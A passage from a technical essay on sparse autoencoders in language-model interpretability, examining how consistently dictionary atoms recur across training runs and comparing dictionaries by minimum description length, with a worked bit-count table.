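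The data don't fit a simple version of the reply, in which each run draws its atoms at random from one large pool of features. Two runs share 42% of their atoms, so 58% have no match in any one comparison. With random draws, 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have no match in eight other runs. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the atoms in each had no match in the other eight. Their fitted curve levels off above zero, so some atoms would apparently never have a match however many runs were added.

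The atoms seem to be of at least two kinds. Some, including many of the most frequently active, appear in nearly every run. The others either come from a pool so large that two runs rarely pick the same one, or aren't features of the model at all. A good interpretability score can't be used to tell these possibilities apart, because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also had atoms that were easy to explain. One would have to test whether the model's later layers respond to the unmatched atoms.

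The reply also weakens the original hypothesis, because if each SAE finds a different selection of real features, no single SAE provides all the features the model uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a universal list, and suggest thinking of features as categories that one can keep dividing into smaller ones.

Agreement between training runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct either. PCA gives the same components on every run without finding the network's features. Fel and colleagues' vision SAEs became far more consistent across runs when their atoms had to stay near averages of data points, while the fit hardly changed. Some agreement may therefore come from restrictions on the atoms or from the covariance of the activations.

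Agreement between runs can be measured by the average cosine between each atom and its closest counterpart in another run. Random atoms also show some agreement on this measure, because the closest of many random atoms always has some positive cosine. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* gives a formula that predicted this random value to within 0.03%. Liu also followed SAEs through training on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when the atoms of different runs agreed no better than random ones. Their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 further epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random value.

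If this happens in larger models, some of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found may come from stopping training too early, which would be consistent with their result for longer training. The same effect would also make explained variance an especially poor guide to when to stop. Agreement measured partway through training can mislead too. When Liu restarted inactive atoms during training, agreement rose briefly to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level reached without restarts.

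On one layer of Pythia-410M, the cosines between Liu's SAEs were 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value across a wide range of dictionary sizes. These ratios are higher than 2.44, but the random value is smaller in more dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions it is about 0.09 to 0.12 for dictionaries of a few hundred to ten thousand atoms, so the cosines were probably between 0.4 and 0.6. That is well above chance but too low for most atoms to be the same. Liu compares the SAEs with isotropic directions. SAEs trained on covariance-matched noise would be a better baseline, and they might agree more than isotropic directions do.

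### Counting the bits in a description

Another way to compare dictionaries is by minimum description length, which favors the one that gives the shortest complete description of the activations. The description must include the atoms, the indices of the active atoms for each token, and their coefficients. If two dictionaries leave different errors, it must also include enough about the residual to bring both to the same accuracy. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed judging SAEs this way in *Interpretability as compression* (2024). Paulo and Belrose cite that paper among the works questioning whether a flat list of atoms can capture a hierarchy of concepts.

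Description length deals easily with the dictionary that copies every data point. Suppose we describe Korznikov and colleagues' 500 million training activations and use 8 bits for every number, in the atoms and the coefficients alike. The cost per token is:

| | One atom per token | SAE with 73,728 atoms, k = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 29 bits | 1,641 bits |
| Coefficients | 0 | 1,280 bits |
| Share of the dictionary | 18,432 bits | 3 bits |
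| Total | 18,461 bits | 2,924 bits |
| Error | only rounding | about 15% |

Copying every activation into the dictionary makes the full description 29 bits per token longer than a list of the activations, because the dictionary is as large as the data and each token also needs a 29-bit index. Counting only active atoms ignores the dictionary's size, so copying looks perfect by that measure, with k = 1. The SAE's dictionary adds almost nothing per token because all 500 million tokens share it.

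The totals are for different errors, so the SAE's advantage is smaller than it looks. The best possible code for isotropic noise needs about 3,150 bits to reach an error of 15%, and the SAE's description is only 7% shorter. The coefficients probably don't need 8 bits each, and with 4 bits each the SAE's total falls to about 2,280 bits. It would fall further if some atoms were used much more often than others, because those atoms could have shorter indices.

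A code that uses only the covariance of the activations may need fewer bits than the SAE at the same error. With the spectrum assumed earlier for Gemma-2-2B, reverse water-filling gives a minimum of about 1,720 bits for matched noise at that error. Practical codes need somewhat more than this, so the covariance code and the SAE are roughly comparable. This measure, too, gives no clear evidence that the 160-atom SAE captures anything beyond covariance.

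The sparser SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on Llama-3.1-8B looks better. It uses 64 of 16,384 atoms, so recording which atoms are active takes about 600 bits, and 4-bit coefficients take another 256. Encoding matched noise with the assumed spectrum requires about 2,370 bits for the same error outside the first component. But if the variance stopped after 1,000 components, that minimum would fall to about 620 bits, less than the SAE's total of about 856.

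Counting the bits needed to identify the active atoms also helps decide whether a larger dictionary is worthwhile. Doubling the number of atoms adds about one bit for each active atom, or 160 bits per token. If the residual is spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions, doubling shortens the total description only when the error falls by at least 9%, for example from 15% to 13.6%. On isotropic noise, doubling the dictionary reduces the smallest possible error by about a tenth, so the total description gets almost no shorter. A clearly shorter description, rather than just a lower error, would therefore be evidence of structure in the activations.

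Description length would not be enough to identify the atoms. Two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization have the same number of atoms and the same k. If they also reach the same error, their descriptions are about equally long, even when they share only 30% of their features. Description length also doesn't account for what the network does with the activations. In Apollo Research's thought experiment, the 500 atoms along the curve could well give a shorter description than the 100 directions that the later layers actually use.
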